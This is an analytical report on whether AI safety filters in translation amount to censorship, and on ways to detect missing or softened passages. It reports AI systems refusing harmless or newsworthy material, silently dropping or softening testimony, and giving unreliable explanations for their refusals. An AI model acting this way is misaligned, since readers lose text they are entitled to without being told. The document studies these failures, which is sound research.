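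What a model refuses can also change without notice. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat passages from Wikipedia on 421 topics. This task is close to translation because the text already exists. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, although the researchers had chosen Wikipedia for its neutral tone. They repeated the test over several months and found changes that the companies had not announced. GPT-4.1 refused substantially more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. Both subjects were in the news, but the test could not show what caused the changes.

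The purposes of safety filters and censorship partly overlap. Unlike a rule against naming Xi Jinping, a filter for sex, violence and hatred does not protect a ruler. But Merkle observes that overt censorship in the West now mainly targets hate and obscenity, in the name of the public good. A filter's purpose therefore differs clearly from Franco's purpose in suppressing rival politics, but much less clearly from his purpose in suppressing sexually explicit books.

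Random variation distinguishes a filter from a censor more clearly. PaLM's filter blocked the hair salon story on some attempts and passed it on others, which suggests that it wasn't designed to hide the story. Results can also vary by language. *Whose Safety?* (Isackson, 2026), an opinion article, reports that Gemini refused a question in French about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris, then freely answered a similar one in English. Isackson sees corporate interests behind such filters, but a single pair of questions can't establish a motive.

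Human censors leave some room for bargaining. Joseph Esherick, for example, talked his Chinese publisher out of most of the changes it wanted. A developer can sometimes loosen a filter, but someone who reads the finished translation has nobody to bargain with and may not know that the filter affected it.

In principle, the largest difference between a safety filter and a censor is that the filter leaves the reader other options. Google Translate, for example, skipped none of the sentences that GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 left out. But switching tools helps only someone who knows that text is missing, and a different app may run on the same model. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, says in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that one restriction on any model can affect every product built on it.

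### The argument that a filter censors

The argument for the label has four premises, and each faces a serious objection.

1. **The filter suppresses expression.** A defender of the filter can answer that the original is untouched and anyone may still translate it. But the English text of Robert Hass's preface also survived, and the Chinese edition was still incomplete. For a reader who has only the translation, the blocked passage is gone.
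2. **It does so because of the content.** The blacksmith's workshop counts against this, since the filter apparently misread a single word. The accusation of sexual assault does not, because it arguably fell within Google's definition of sexual content.
3. **The provider has authority over what people can read.** This is the weakest premise. Google can't ban a book or punish a translator for using another tool. It has more power over people who didn't choose the tool, such as a witness whose statement a court runs through its one approved system.
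4. **Suppressing expression in this way is censorship, whatever the motive.** If so, a newspaper that withholds the names of rape victims is a censor too. One can accept that and hold that some censorship is justified, as Merkle does in calling it a social good or ill depending on why and how people use it. The label then no longer shows that anyone did wrong.

The argument that a safety filter is a censor is fairly strong when it affects a reader who couldn't choose the tool and wasn't told that text was missing, but weak when it affects a developer who can turn the filter off.

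### The argument that it is a product limit or a mistake

Private ownership doesn't rule out censorship. Tencent and China's private publishers are companies, and a government's demands, or fear of them, can determine what a company removes. The opposing argument is that AI providers, as companies, may decide what their products do, just as the publisher of a bilingual dictionary may leave out obscenities. The comparison is imperfect, because a customer who uploads a document for translation expects the whole document back.

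A second premise is that filters exist to prevent harm, but censors have generally given the same reason. Merkle traces censorship partly to a fear that a message will corrupt individuals or society. *Censorship* (Berensmeyer, Buelens and Demoor, 2019) usefully defines it as the suppression of speech "that not everyone considers harmful". By this definition, blocking a prisoner's account of his own beating is censorship, but blocking instructions for making nerve gas hardly counts, because almost everyone agrees that they are dangerous.

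Defenders can also argue that wrong blocks are errors, and that nobody censors by accident. This is less persuasive when the company knows roughly how often its filter is wrong than when it could not have foreseen the error. Suppose a strict setting lets through 10 harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless ones, while a looser setting lets through 20 and wrongly blocks 200. A company that picks the strict setting doesn't intend any particular wrong block, but it has accepted 800 more of them to stop 10 harmful answers. It has therefore made a decision about content, which may be right for a children's chatbot and wrong for a war archive.

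The last premise is that customers can take a product's limits into account and buy something else, but they can do that only if they know the limits. "Product limit" therefore fits a restriction that the provider states openly, and "mistake" fits an unforeseen misreading. Neither term is a very good fit for a filter that often removes testimony without telling the reader.

### Three cases

The two arguments lead to different conclusions about the blocked memoir. Google had no evident wish to hide an Ottoman soldier's life, and for Merve Tekgürler, who could switch off the adjustable filters, the blocks were close to a product limit. A student who later received the incomplete English text could not have changed the filters, and the cuts would have removed violent and sexual passages, much as an expurgated edition does. The case for calling this censorship is stronger from the student's position,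 even though the software and the missing sentences are the same.

A translation service that drops a leader's name is much easier to classify. Tencent's rules against Xi's name protected a ruler, resulted from state pressure and gave users no notice. Calling them a product limit would leave out the main reason for them. But the strict legal definition of censorship does not clearly cover this case either, because a company deleted the text and officials may not have seen it. The definition would have to include censorship that a government delegates to companies.

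Suppose, however, that an American model left out the same name because a harassment filter wrongly flagged a sarcastic remark about Xi. The user would receive an identical translation and could not see that the motive was different.

A publisher that openly declines a book is not a censor on the narrow definition, because the text stays intact, the author knows what happened and another publisher may accept it. Bourdieu's broader definition still counts the refusal as censorship, since the publisher controls access to print. This is a good reason not to rely on the broad definition when assigning blame. Even an open refusal can be an effect of censorship, though. If mainland Chinese publishers turned down Hillary Clinton's *Hard Choices* out of fear of the authorities, their refusals were an example.

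### Open refusal and quiet omission

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) use "censorship" without requiring intent, which they say outsiders often can't assess. They call it hard censorship when a model refuses or gives a placeholder answer, and soft censorship when it answers but leaves out or plays down something important. By their definition, softening and silent omission in a translation would both be soft censorship.

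They divide hard censorship into three kinds: an error from the service, a canned message that appears word for word in many answers, and a refusal written by the model itself. The first two suggest a separate filter, while the third suggests that the refusal comes from the model's training.

The researchers compared 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. They used the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Another language model compared the 156,486 answers with Wikipedia and classified 3.3% as refusals and a further 8.8% as hallucinations, meaning that the answer did not match the person.

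The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused often in Russian, and most often when asked about people born in Russia. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China. Noels and colleagues conclude that censorship is mostly tailored to a provider's home audience, though many of the models showed no such pattern. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. So if a model refuses most often about people from its home country, that is not enough to show that the company is protecting its government.

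The two Gemini entries, with filters and without, used different versions of the model, so the filters may not explain the whole difference between them. But the entry with filters returned far more error messages, which suggests the filters caused them. The Russian models and, rarely, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan returned canned messages.

Measuring omissions was harder because there is no agreed list of what a short biography should contain, so the researchers used agreement among the models as the standard. A judging model recorded whether each answer described the person as helping or harming human rights or the UN's development goals, or as committing or fighting international crimes. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a point, leaving it out counted as soft censorship. In English, for example, the models agreed on at least one crime for 310 figures from one group of developed countries,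 and GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9% of them.

Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had the highest rates of omission. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out about them, which a count of refusals would have missed. The evidence is thin, because the models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 figures born in China, so a single omission changes the rate by 11 percentage points. All three models also wrote shorter answers than most, and shorter answers leave out more of everything. Most of the models on the panel were Western, which may make the others appear to omit more.

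The refusal count also has errors. The judging model recorded a refusal when Gemini replied that there were two well-known men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut.

Soft censorship should be easier to define in translation than in biography, because the source text determines what the answer should contain and nobody has to infer it from other models' answers.

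### Separating political refusals from safety refusals

In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which refusals are political. They treated censorship as the subset of refusals that suppress politically sensitive content. Their 3,600 prompts came from tweets that governments or the platform had removed in five countries, and from a list of questions sensitive in China, which they adapted to other countries.

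The researchers first gave each full prompt to seven models. They then reduced the prompt to its topic and tested whether the models could answer questions about it. For example, a request for ways to undermine China's claim to Taiwan might become a question about Taiwan's international recognition. If a model refused even the milder version, the researchers counted the refusal as censorship because they reasoned that little harmful intent remained. The percentages below exclude irrelevant or nonsensical answers.

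| Model | Refused the full request | Refused the topic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

Yadav and colleagues single out Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek R1 as models that actively censor. The result for Llama 3.1 is weak, because 87% of its answers to the topic questions were irrelevant or nonsensical, and only 3.5% of all its answers were complete refusals. The DeepSeek R1 result is more suggestive. The model is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further, and it refused topics far more often than Llama 3.3 did, so the extra training may be responsible.

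The method can't fully separate political censorship from safety filtering. Reducing a request to its topic removes the harmful instruction along with much of the political detail, so a fall in refusals could come from removing either. Some topics, such as a bombing, also sound dangerous on their own. The researchers also interpret refusals inconsistently, describing a fall in them as a sign of political censorship in one place and counting those that remain as censorship in another.

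One of their examples suggests a better test. Qwen refused to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle in international forums on Taiwan's behalf, but explained how France could challenge the European Union's authority in the same forums. Because the requests are so similar, the political subject is the most likely reason for the difference. A researcher could test translation the same way, by sending a model one hostile passage several times and changing only the name of the leader.

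The Oversight Board's study, published in July 2026, used matched requests on a larger scale. In March, its researchers asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey punish such criticism, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no laws against it or don't enforce them. The models refused 34% of requests about the five restrictive countries and 14% of the rest. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where such criticism is legal. They had switched off the cloud platforms' safety filters, so the figures count only the models' own refusals.

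A general bias towards rulers is unlikely to explain the pattern, even though it appears to serve them. When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments that permit criticism. They were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for the other places. Many of the models may have treated criticism of a harsh government as dangerous for the user. DeepSeek's models are an exception, since DeepSeek-V3 gave a favourable opinion of China's authorities in all 60 of its answers.

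The refusals for Taiwan are also hard to explain by local law alone. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwan doesn't punish such criticism, so the model may have been reacting to the dispute with China. The report gives conflicting refusal rates for several other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, but its figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent.

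The models' own explanations did not help identify the motive. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to make a flyer against Xi "or any other political leader", then made every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that such statements do not reliably show why a model refused.

One possible cause is "censorship bias", which a model acquires by learning from censored text, without a decision by anyone at an AI company. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt describe it in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. They asked popular models the same questions in simplified characters, the standard in mainland China, and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT described festivals and farming and mentioned "some tense relations"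 with the Han majority, but in traditional characters it described camps and genocide. They also searched Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training, for 326 websites that follow Chinese censorship rules, and found material from 325 of them.

A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 also found that government-influenced text can affect American models. According to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), the researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to steer chatbots, but they expect governments to try.

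Commentators disagree about how much intent matters. Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) discusses the US Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on companies that secretly train models to distort answers for ideological reasons. Calvert considers that threat speculative and calls the refusals in the Oversight Board's study censorship. The Board uses the term "censorship-by-proxy" whether or not the effect is deliberate. Its companion article, *An Export We Don't Want*, argues that the effect on people's rights is a concern whatever the cause.

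The Board wants companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. A company could do this for a rule it wrote itself, but doing so would be much harder for a bias that a model picked up from censored text, because the company may not know the bias is there.

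## How missing passages are found

Only a comparison with the source can show that a passage is missing from a translation. A wrong number or a garbled clause may puzzle readers and send them back to the source, but the sentences on either side of an omission often fit together, as they did in the invented witness statement. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had professional translators mark omissions and invented content in machine translations, but discarded garbled output. They reasoned that readers can tell that a garbled sentence is bad, whereas a translation with an omission is mostly fluent and can mislead readers into trusting it.

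Even people who have both the source and the translation overlook omissions. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, ran an automatic detector on translations that three human raters had already checked, and it found some omitted or added content that all three had missed.

### Checking the logs

Missing passages are easiest to find for a developer with the pipeline's logs, who can count the safety codes and empty responses and list the affected segments without reading either language.

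A model can drop text and still finish normally. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a translation website that checked each response for empty output, leaked instructions and untranslated text. A 30-paragraph piece came back as one fluent paragraph, which passed every check. Repeated attempts had the same result, and the program marked the piece complete each time. The saved document had 600 paragraphs, while the source had 629. Yu does not explain why the model did this, and it may have had nothing to do with safety.

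Yu then added a rule for longer pieces that rejects a translation if it has both fewer than 70% as many paragraphs as the source and fewer than 15% as many characters. This would catch a repeat of the incident. But if a model dropped 15 of 30 equally long paragraphs, the translation would usually still have far more than 15% as many characters as the source, so the rule would accept it.

Developers can't always tell from logs whether a filter or a technical fault caused an empty response. Resending the failed segments, as Tekgürler did with the Ottoman memoir, helps distinguish the two. Suppose that random network faults affect 1% of requests. Out of 10,000 segments, about 100 would fail on the first attempt, about one of those would fail again on the second, and probably none would fail a third time. A segment that fails all three times very likely contains something that triggers a block.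 This assumes that the faults are independent, but an outage could make every attempt fail, so it helps to spread the attempts over several hours.

A segment's passing on a later attempt does not rule out a filter, as PaLM's mixed results on the hair salon story showed. Recording how often each segment fails is better than labeling it as blocked or not.

### Comparing lengths and matching sentences

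Someone who has both texts but no logs can start by comparing their lengths. If a translator's English chapters usually run 20% longer than the source and one runs 30% shorter, that chapter needs checking. But losing one sentence out of 300 shortens a document by only about 0.3%, much less than the normal variation. Comparing paragraph by paragraph works better, since losing one sentence out of five shortens a paragraph by about 20%.

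Sentence alignment is more precise. A program splits the source and the translation into sentences and pairs those with similar meanings, keeping them in order. A source sentence with no good match may have been omitted from the translation. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SEGALE based on this idea.

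The most important setting is the penalty for leaving a sentence unpaired. If it is too high, the program pairs an untranslated sentence with an unrelated one, which hides the gap, and if it is too low, the program leaves correctly translated sentences unpaired. SEGALE starts with a high penalty and lowers it in small steps. When the share of unpaired sentences jumps, or the remaining pairs become suspiciously good, it returns to the previous value.

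To test SEGALE, the researchers randomly deleted 10% of the sentences from machine translations. SEGALE marked 5.8% of sentences as unpaired, compared with 0.7% when nothing was missing. This difference is enough to show that a document has a problem, but not to find every gap. SEGALE handled differences in sentence boundaries fairly well. When the researchers merged 10% of neighbouring source sentences, the unpaired share rose only to 1.2%.

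Tests with SEGALE on whole books found that many open models drop or add much more text as the input gets longer. A gap in a long translation can therefore come from the model's limits rather than a filter.

### A method for finding cuts in Chinese editions

Streisand and colleagues wanted to find cuts in printed translations, for which the public has no logs. Their method has six steps.

1. Google Translate turns the Chinese edition back into English. This is called back-translation.
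2. A program divides the back-translation and the English original into paragraphs.
3. A language model converts each paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the meanings are nearly the same and usually much lower when they are unrelated.
4. The program pairs the paragraphs one to one, choosing the set of pairs with the best total similarity. It does not count a pair below a set threshold as a match.
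5. Within each matched pair of paragraphs, it repeats the process for sentences.
6. It marks unmatched sentences as possible cuts and poorly matched ones as possible changes. A person then checks them in context.

Step 4 is an assignment problem. A pair of paragraphs with similarity *s* gets a weight of −*s* if *s* is at least the threshold *t*, and a positive weight otherwise. The program finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total weight.

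Requiring one-to-one pairs prevents a common mistake. Suppose a book has two similar paragraphs about the Cultural Revolution and the publisher cut one from the translation. If the program matched each original paragraph to its closest translation, it might match both to the surviving paragraph and would then not report the cut.

The researchers tried the method on the fifth chapter of Sabina Knight's *Chinese Literature: A Very Short Introduction*. They found that the Chinese edition left out 31 sentences, including five whole paragraphs. It also left out one word elsewhere and changed another.

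| Topic | Sentences cut |
|---|---|
| Gao Xingjian, winner of the 2000 Nobel Prize in Literature | 14 |
| Cultural Revolution | 6 |
| Tiananmen killings | 4 |
| Trade in blood plasma in Henan province | 3 |
| Mao Zedong | 2 |
| Great Leap Forward | 1 |
| Censorship of books | 1 |

The researchers counted a sentence under every topic it covered, so the number of different sentences may be slightly below 31.

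The case study shows that the method can find real cuts and that these cuts cluster around political subjects. It does not show how many cuts the program missed, because the researchers had no independent list to compare with its results. They also don't report how many false alarms they dismissed.

A predictable false alarm occurs when the translator splits one sentence into two. Streisand and colleagues give the example "Wear whatever you want, don't wait until you are my age". The program can match only one of the two translated sentences with the original, so it reports the other as missing, although the translator has cut nothing. The researchers suggest joining an unmatched sentence to its neighbour and checking whether the similarity rises.

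The back-translation also has to be complete. If a filtered language model produced it, the model might block a passage that the Chinese publisher had kept, and the program would wrongly report that passage as cut.

### A worked example

Suppose that a memoir in English has appeared in another language, and a researcher has turned four sentences of the translation back into English.

| Original | Back-translation |
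|---|---|
| A. The guards woke us before dawn. | 1. The guards woke us before sunrise. |
| B. They beat Tomas to death. | 2. Tomas died after an incident with the guards. |
| C. The commander laughed and ordered us to bury him. | 3. We dug the grave. |
| D. We dug the grave, and then they marched us to the river. | 4. Then they marched us to the river. |

The program calculates the similarity of every possible pair. The scores here are invented.

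| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| **B** | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **C** | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| **D** | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

In this example, the threshold for a match is 0.40, and the program flags any match below 0.75 as a possible change. The best pairing is A with 1, B with 2 and D with 3, for a total of 0.94 + 0.62 + 0.71 = 2.27. Pairing D with 4 instead would total 2.22.

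Sentence C has no match, so the program correctly reports a possible cut. It flags B because the similarity score of 0.62 is below the 0.75 threshold, and a person comparing the two versions will see that the translation has turned a killing into "an incident". The program also flags sentence 4 and the match between D and 3, but both are false alarms because the translation splits D into sentences 3 and 4. If the program joined 3 and 4, their similarity with D might rise to 0.93, and both alarms would disappear.

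The results depend heavily on the thresholds. If the program flagged only matches below 0.60, it would accept the softened sentence. If the threshold for a match were 0.35 instead of 0.40, the best pairing would be A with 1, B with 2, C with 3 and D with 4, for a total of 2.60. The program would then report the missing order to bury Tomas as a changed sentence instead of a cut.

### Finding missing words and phrases

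A translation can also omit a phrase from a sentence that otherwise matches the source well. Vamvas and Sennrich look for these omissions with contrastive conditioning, which uses an ordinary translation model to calculate how probable a given translation is.

Take the source sentence "The officer shot him in front of me" and a translation that means only "The officer shot him". The program calculates the probability of this translation given the full source. It then deletes "in front of me" from the source and calculates the probability again. If the translation becomes more probable, it fits the shortened source better, which suggests that the translator left the phrase out. The program repeats this for other phrases, using a grammatical analysis to choose which ones to delete. Its score is the average log-probability of the words (strictly, word fragments) in the translation *Y*, given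 the source *X*:

score(*Y* | *X*) = (1/|*Y*|) × Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *X*, *y*₁ … *yᵢ*₋₁)

The method doesn't need a second translation for comparison or access to the system that produced the one being checked. On Chinese–English translations, it found 62% of the sentences in which human raters had marked an omission, but only about 26% of its alarms agreed with the raters. On English–German translations, the figures were 19% and 22%. Some of the apparent false alarms were real omissions the raters had missed. A person would still have to check each alarm, and Vamvas and Sennrich recommend the method as an aid to human editors.

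*Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) describes a simpler test. A program had Google Translate and Bing translate a phrase by itself and again inside a longer text. It reported a problem if too many words from the first translation were missing from the second. Using 200 English news sentences, it found 123 faulty Chinese translations by Google and 142 by Bing, including omissions. Nearly four in five of its reports were correct. But the test will miss a softened slur if the model softens it both by itself and in context, because the two translations will agree.

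Omissions are also harder to find in long documents, because a word missing from one place may occur elsewhere. In the witness statement, the English translation omits the sentence "The officer shot him in front of me", but the word "officer" survives in the sentence before it, so a program that searches the whole translation will still find a match. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2026) addresses this by first matching large blocks of the two texts, then narrowing the search in steps down to individual words.

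On professionally checked machine translations, the program gave an omitted word a higher warning score than a correctly translated one about 87% of the time for English–German and 79% for Japanese–Chinese. Guessing would give 50%. Without the narrowing, the figures were 83% and 73%.

Missing passages are harder to find in less common languages. Dale and colleagues compared detectors in 18 translation directions and found that omissions were generally harder to detect than invented content. Several methods that worked well for languages such as German and Spanish did much worse for Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba, and one dropped almost to chance. The best omission detector measured how much each source word had contributed to the translation. This requires access to the translation model's internals, which customers of a commercial service generally lack. An investigator with a statement in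 Tigrinya may therefore have few reliable automatic checks apart from the logs.

### Why quality scores can miss omissions

Many automatic quality scores are poor at detecting missing passages. Gemini's chrF score on the Ottoman memoirs, for example, did not reflect the missing sentences. Wang and colleagues deleted one or two sentences from machine translations and found that MetricX-24, a more advanced score, also had limited sensitivity to the loss.

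Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a standard scheme for human checkers, has a category for content that is in the source but missing from the translation. Deciding where to mark these omissions is part of the difficulty, because checkers normally highlight the faulty words in the translation, and an omission has none. The MQM-based guidelines in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore have checkers highlight the missing content only in the source.

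*xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) automated part of this work with a model that labels each word of the translation as correct or as a minor, major or critical error. To calculate one part of the score, the program adds 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 10 for each critical one, then subtracts the total from 25 and divides by 25. A translation with one critical error gets (25 − 10)/25 = 0.6. If a translation leaves out "in front of me" but gets everything else right, there is no wrong word to label, so this part of the score should be 1. xCOMET also estimates the overall quality directly, and that estimate may fall, but the highlighted words, which are meant to show an editor where the problems are, cannot include the missing phrase.

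### Recognising refusals by their wording

Someone who has only the translation can still look for refusals. A keyword search finds only the phrases on its list, while a refusal classifier is a model trained to recognise refusals even when their wording is unfamiliar.

In *Translate, then Detect*, the Meta researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if a classifier called Minos put the probability of refusal above 95%. Annotators then checked some of the flagged answers. All of those were real refusals when the source was Thai or German, compared with 75% for Malayalam and 40% for Levantine Arabic. Some samples may have had as few as ten answers, so these percentages are rough. The annotators did not check answers that Minos had not flagged, so the test does not show how many refusals Minos missed.

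Refusal classifiers also miss softening, however accurate they are. Nothing in the wording of "He died after an incident with the guards" shows that the source described a beating. They miss silent omissions too, because the translation contains no apology to detect. They can also raise false alarms, for example when a character in a novel apologises and refuses to help.

### Whether language models notice what is absent

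A user could give both texts to a language model and ask what is missing. Streisand and colleagues tried this once with an early version of ChatGPT, which correctly identified missing content in a short passage, but larger tests have had less encouraging results.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could find missing lines in poems, lists of numbers and changes to computer code. Each model received the original and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and was asked which lines were missing. A simple program could do this perfectly. The models were graded by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and rarely reports a line that is still there. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average of 71.2%, but it scored 95.4% on numbers and only 30.9% on code.

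The models were much better at noticing additions than omissions. Three models tested on poems with inserted lines all scored about 99.5%, but one of them, GPT-4.1 mini, scored only 30.2% on lines missing from poems. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they could miss cases where a filter has blocked only a sentence or two.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on relevant parts of a text, because a missing line leaves nothing to attend to. In support of this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% when a placeholder marked each gap. But a checker would have to know where the gaps are before it could add placeholders.

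These scores are from early 2025 and are weak evidence of how current models perform on such simple tasks. Studies from 2026 suggest that the weakness persists on harder ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check medical notes against transcripts of consultations. The researchers removed, added or altered one fact in a note and checked whether the model scored the faulty note lower than the correct one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The models did so in 79% to 94% of cases for additions and alterations, depending on the design of the test, but in only 50% to 63% for omissions. They had to answer without extended reasoning, so a check that allows it might do better.

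Detection improved when the researchers had the model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. With a single prompt of this kind, the model flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete notes, compared with 8.3% and 6.5% for the best of the original designs. The model also had more room to reason, which may account for some of the gain.

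Fox and colleagues did not test translations, but the procedure should work for them. Unlike a medical note, which may properly leave things out, a translation should contain everything in the source, so the source sentences can serve as the list. A checker could number them and ask the model to quote the words that translate each one.

The weakness also appears with images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine recent models on images from which an essential part of an object had been erased. The models noticed that the part was missing 40% to 70% of the time, compared with 98% for human annotators. But Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions, though they did no better with other errors.

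### How scholars find cuts in books

The traditional method is collation, a line-by-line comparison of two versions of a text. A skilled reader can recognise softened wording that a similarity score would miss, but PEN found such checks expensive. An automatic comparison that picks out 50 doubtful sentences for a reader to check could make the human work far cheaper.

Archives play the same role as server logs. A Spanish censor's file can show who demanded a cut and why, which scholars can't learn from the printed texts alone. But these files leave out publishers' self-censorship, just as the logs leave out softening.

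Retranslating a book from the original also reveals cuts, because the new version contains passages that the old one lacks. Machine translation makes this comparison easier. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited recent models' English translations of texts in Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, by comparing them with several reference translations. Omission or truncation was the most common type of major error, with 48 cases from Grok 4.3 alone. The audit also shows that differences in length need interpretation, because Pali texts often abbreviate repeated passages and a translation can be short for that reason.

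### What each method misses

| Method | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Logs | Softening, text that a model skips while finishing normally, and blocks whose codes other software has dropped |
| Length ratio | Short gaps, and cuts offset by added text |
| Sentence matching, with or without back-translation | Short phrases missing from a sentence, and softening that keeps most of the meaning |
| Contrastive conditioning and word matching | Softened words that still have a counterpart in the source |
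| Translating a phrase separately | Softening that the model applies every time |
| Refusal classifier | Everything except refusals in words |
| Language model as checker | Many small gaps, especially if the missing fact appears elsewhere in the text |
| Second translation | Passages that both translators left out |

A language model used to check for missing passages may also refuse, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when researchers asked it to judge other models' answers. It is most likely to refuse when checking the passages that are most likely to be missing.

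Comparing texts does not reveal why a passage is missing. That takes a log, an archive or a witness.

Comparison also works only if the source text is complete. A new translation of one of the censored Spanish editions of *Rosemary's Baby* could match its source in every sentence, but it would still lack the two passages about Satan.

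## What readers come to believe when passages are missing

A reader who doesn't know that a translation has a gap takes it for the whole text and draws conclusions from what is absent as well as from what is there. Distortion is the difference between what a reader infers from the cut text and what they would infer from the complete one. The complete text is the standard even when it is untrue. *Mein Kampf*, Adolf Hitler's political autobiography, is full of falsehoods, but a translation that omits his plans still distorts it.

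### Why a gap is not neutral

People expect a witness to report the worst things that happened, so they treat silence as evidence that those things did not happen. Take the invented witness statement whose translation lost a killing and several rapes. Suppose that, before reading it, the investigator sees a 50% chance that soldiers killed someone in that street. Suppose also that a witness to a killing would mention it 90% of the time, and that a witness who saw none would not invent one. If the translation mentions no killing, the investigator's estimate should fall to about 9%:

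(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

The complete statement would have raised the estimate to nearly 100%, so the investigator ends up further from the truth than before reading anything. An investigator who knew that the filter blocks half of all such sentences would put the chance of seeing no mention of a real killing at 55% instead of 10%. The estimate would then fall only to about 35%, though the testimony would still be missing.

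A translation can distort a fact, the tone, or the reader's picture of a person or group. The investigator who never learns of the shooting is missing a fact. If the translation said the man died "after an incident", it would still report the death, but the change in tone would alter the reader's sense of who was to blame. A reader who learns only that the guards marched people to a school and asked for help in the kitchen will form a wrong picture of the guards, even though every sentence in the translation is accurate.

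Three well-known books show these effects on a larger scale. People rather than software changed the text in each case, and their reasons varied.

### *The Second Sex* in English

Simone de Beauvoir's *Le deuxième sexe* (1949) is a philosophical study of the position of women. The first English translation appeared in 1952. It left out 145 of the original 972 pages, about 15%, and gave no sign of the cuts, according to *The Second Sex* (Bauer, 2011), a review of a later translation.

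The publisher's expectations help explain the result. Blanche Knopf, whose husband Alfred ran the publishing house, saw many people in France carrying the book and thought it might be the next Kinsey Report, a famous survey of sexual behaviour. Alfred Knopf gave the translation to a friend, Howard Parshley, a retired zoologist who specialised in human sexuality and had never translated from French professionally. Parshley worked on the book for almost two years and, without enthusiasm, made the substantial cuts Knopf demanded.

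Beauvoir asked Parshley to print her protest against the abridgement in the book itself, but he did not, according to the Canadian Society for Continental Philosophy's *Simone de Beauvoir The Second Sex* (2012). The public learned of the cuts only in 1983, when the philosopher Margaret Simons published an essay on what was missing. Arp, in *The Second Sex by Simone de Beauvoir*, a review for *Ms.* magazine, says the problems had gone unnoticed until then. Anyone with both editions and good French could have found the cuts during those 31 years.

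Parshley's wording misled readers as well. Beauvoir wrote that a woman sees herself and makes her choices according to man's definition of her, not as someone who "exists for herself". In the philosophy Beauvoir drew on, someone who exists for herself shapes her life through her own choices. Parshley wrote instead of woman's "true nature in itself". An English reader would conclude that Beauvoir believed in a fixed female nature that men conceal, a reading Bauer calls the exact reverse of her meaning.

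A smaller change softened one of Beauvoir's claims. She wrote that women's condition had so far made it impossible for a woman to become a genius. Parshley translated this as "practically impossible", which allows for exceptions. Bauer says the claim's starkness is critical to Beauvoir's view, and that Parshley often adjusted her claims to suit his own judgement.

These examples show what English readers were given to read, not how many drew the wrong conclusion. But people who read Beauvoir only in Parshley's translation had good reason to think her a less rigorous philosopher than she was, because he had removed or muddled the evidence of her rigor.

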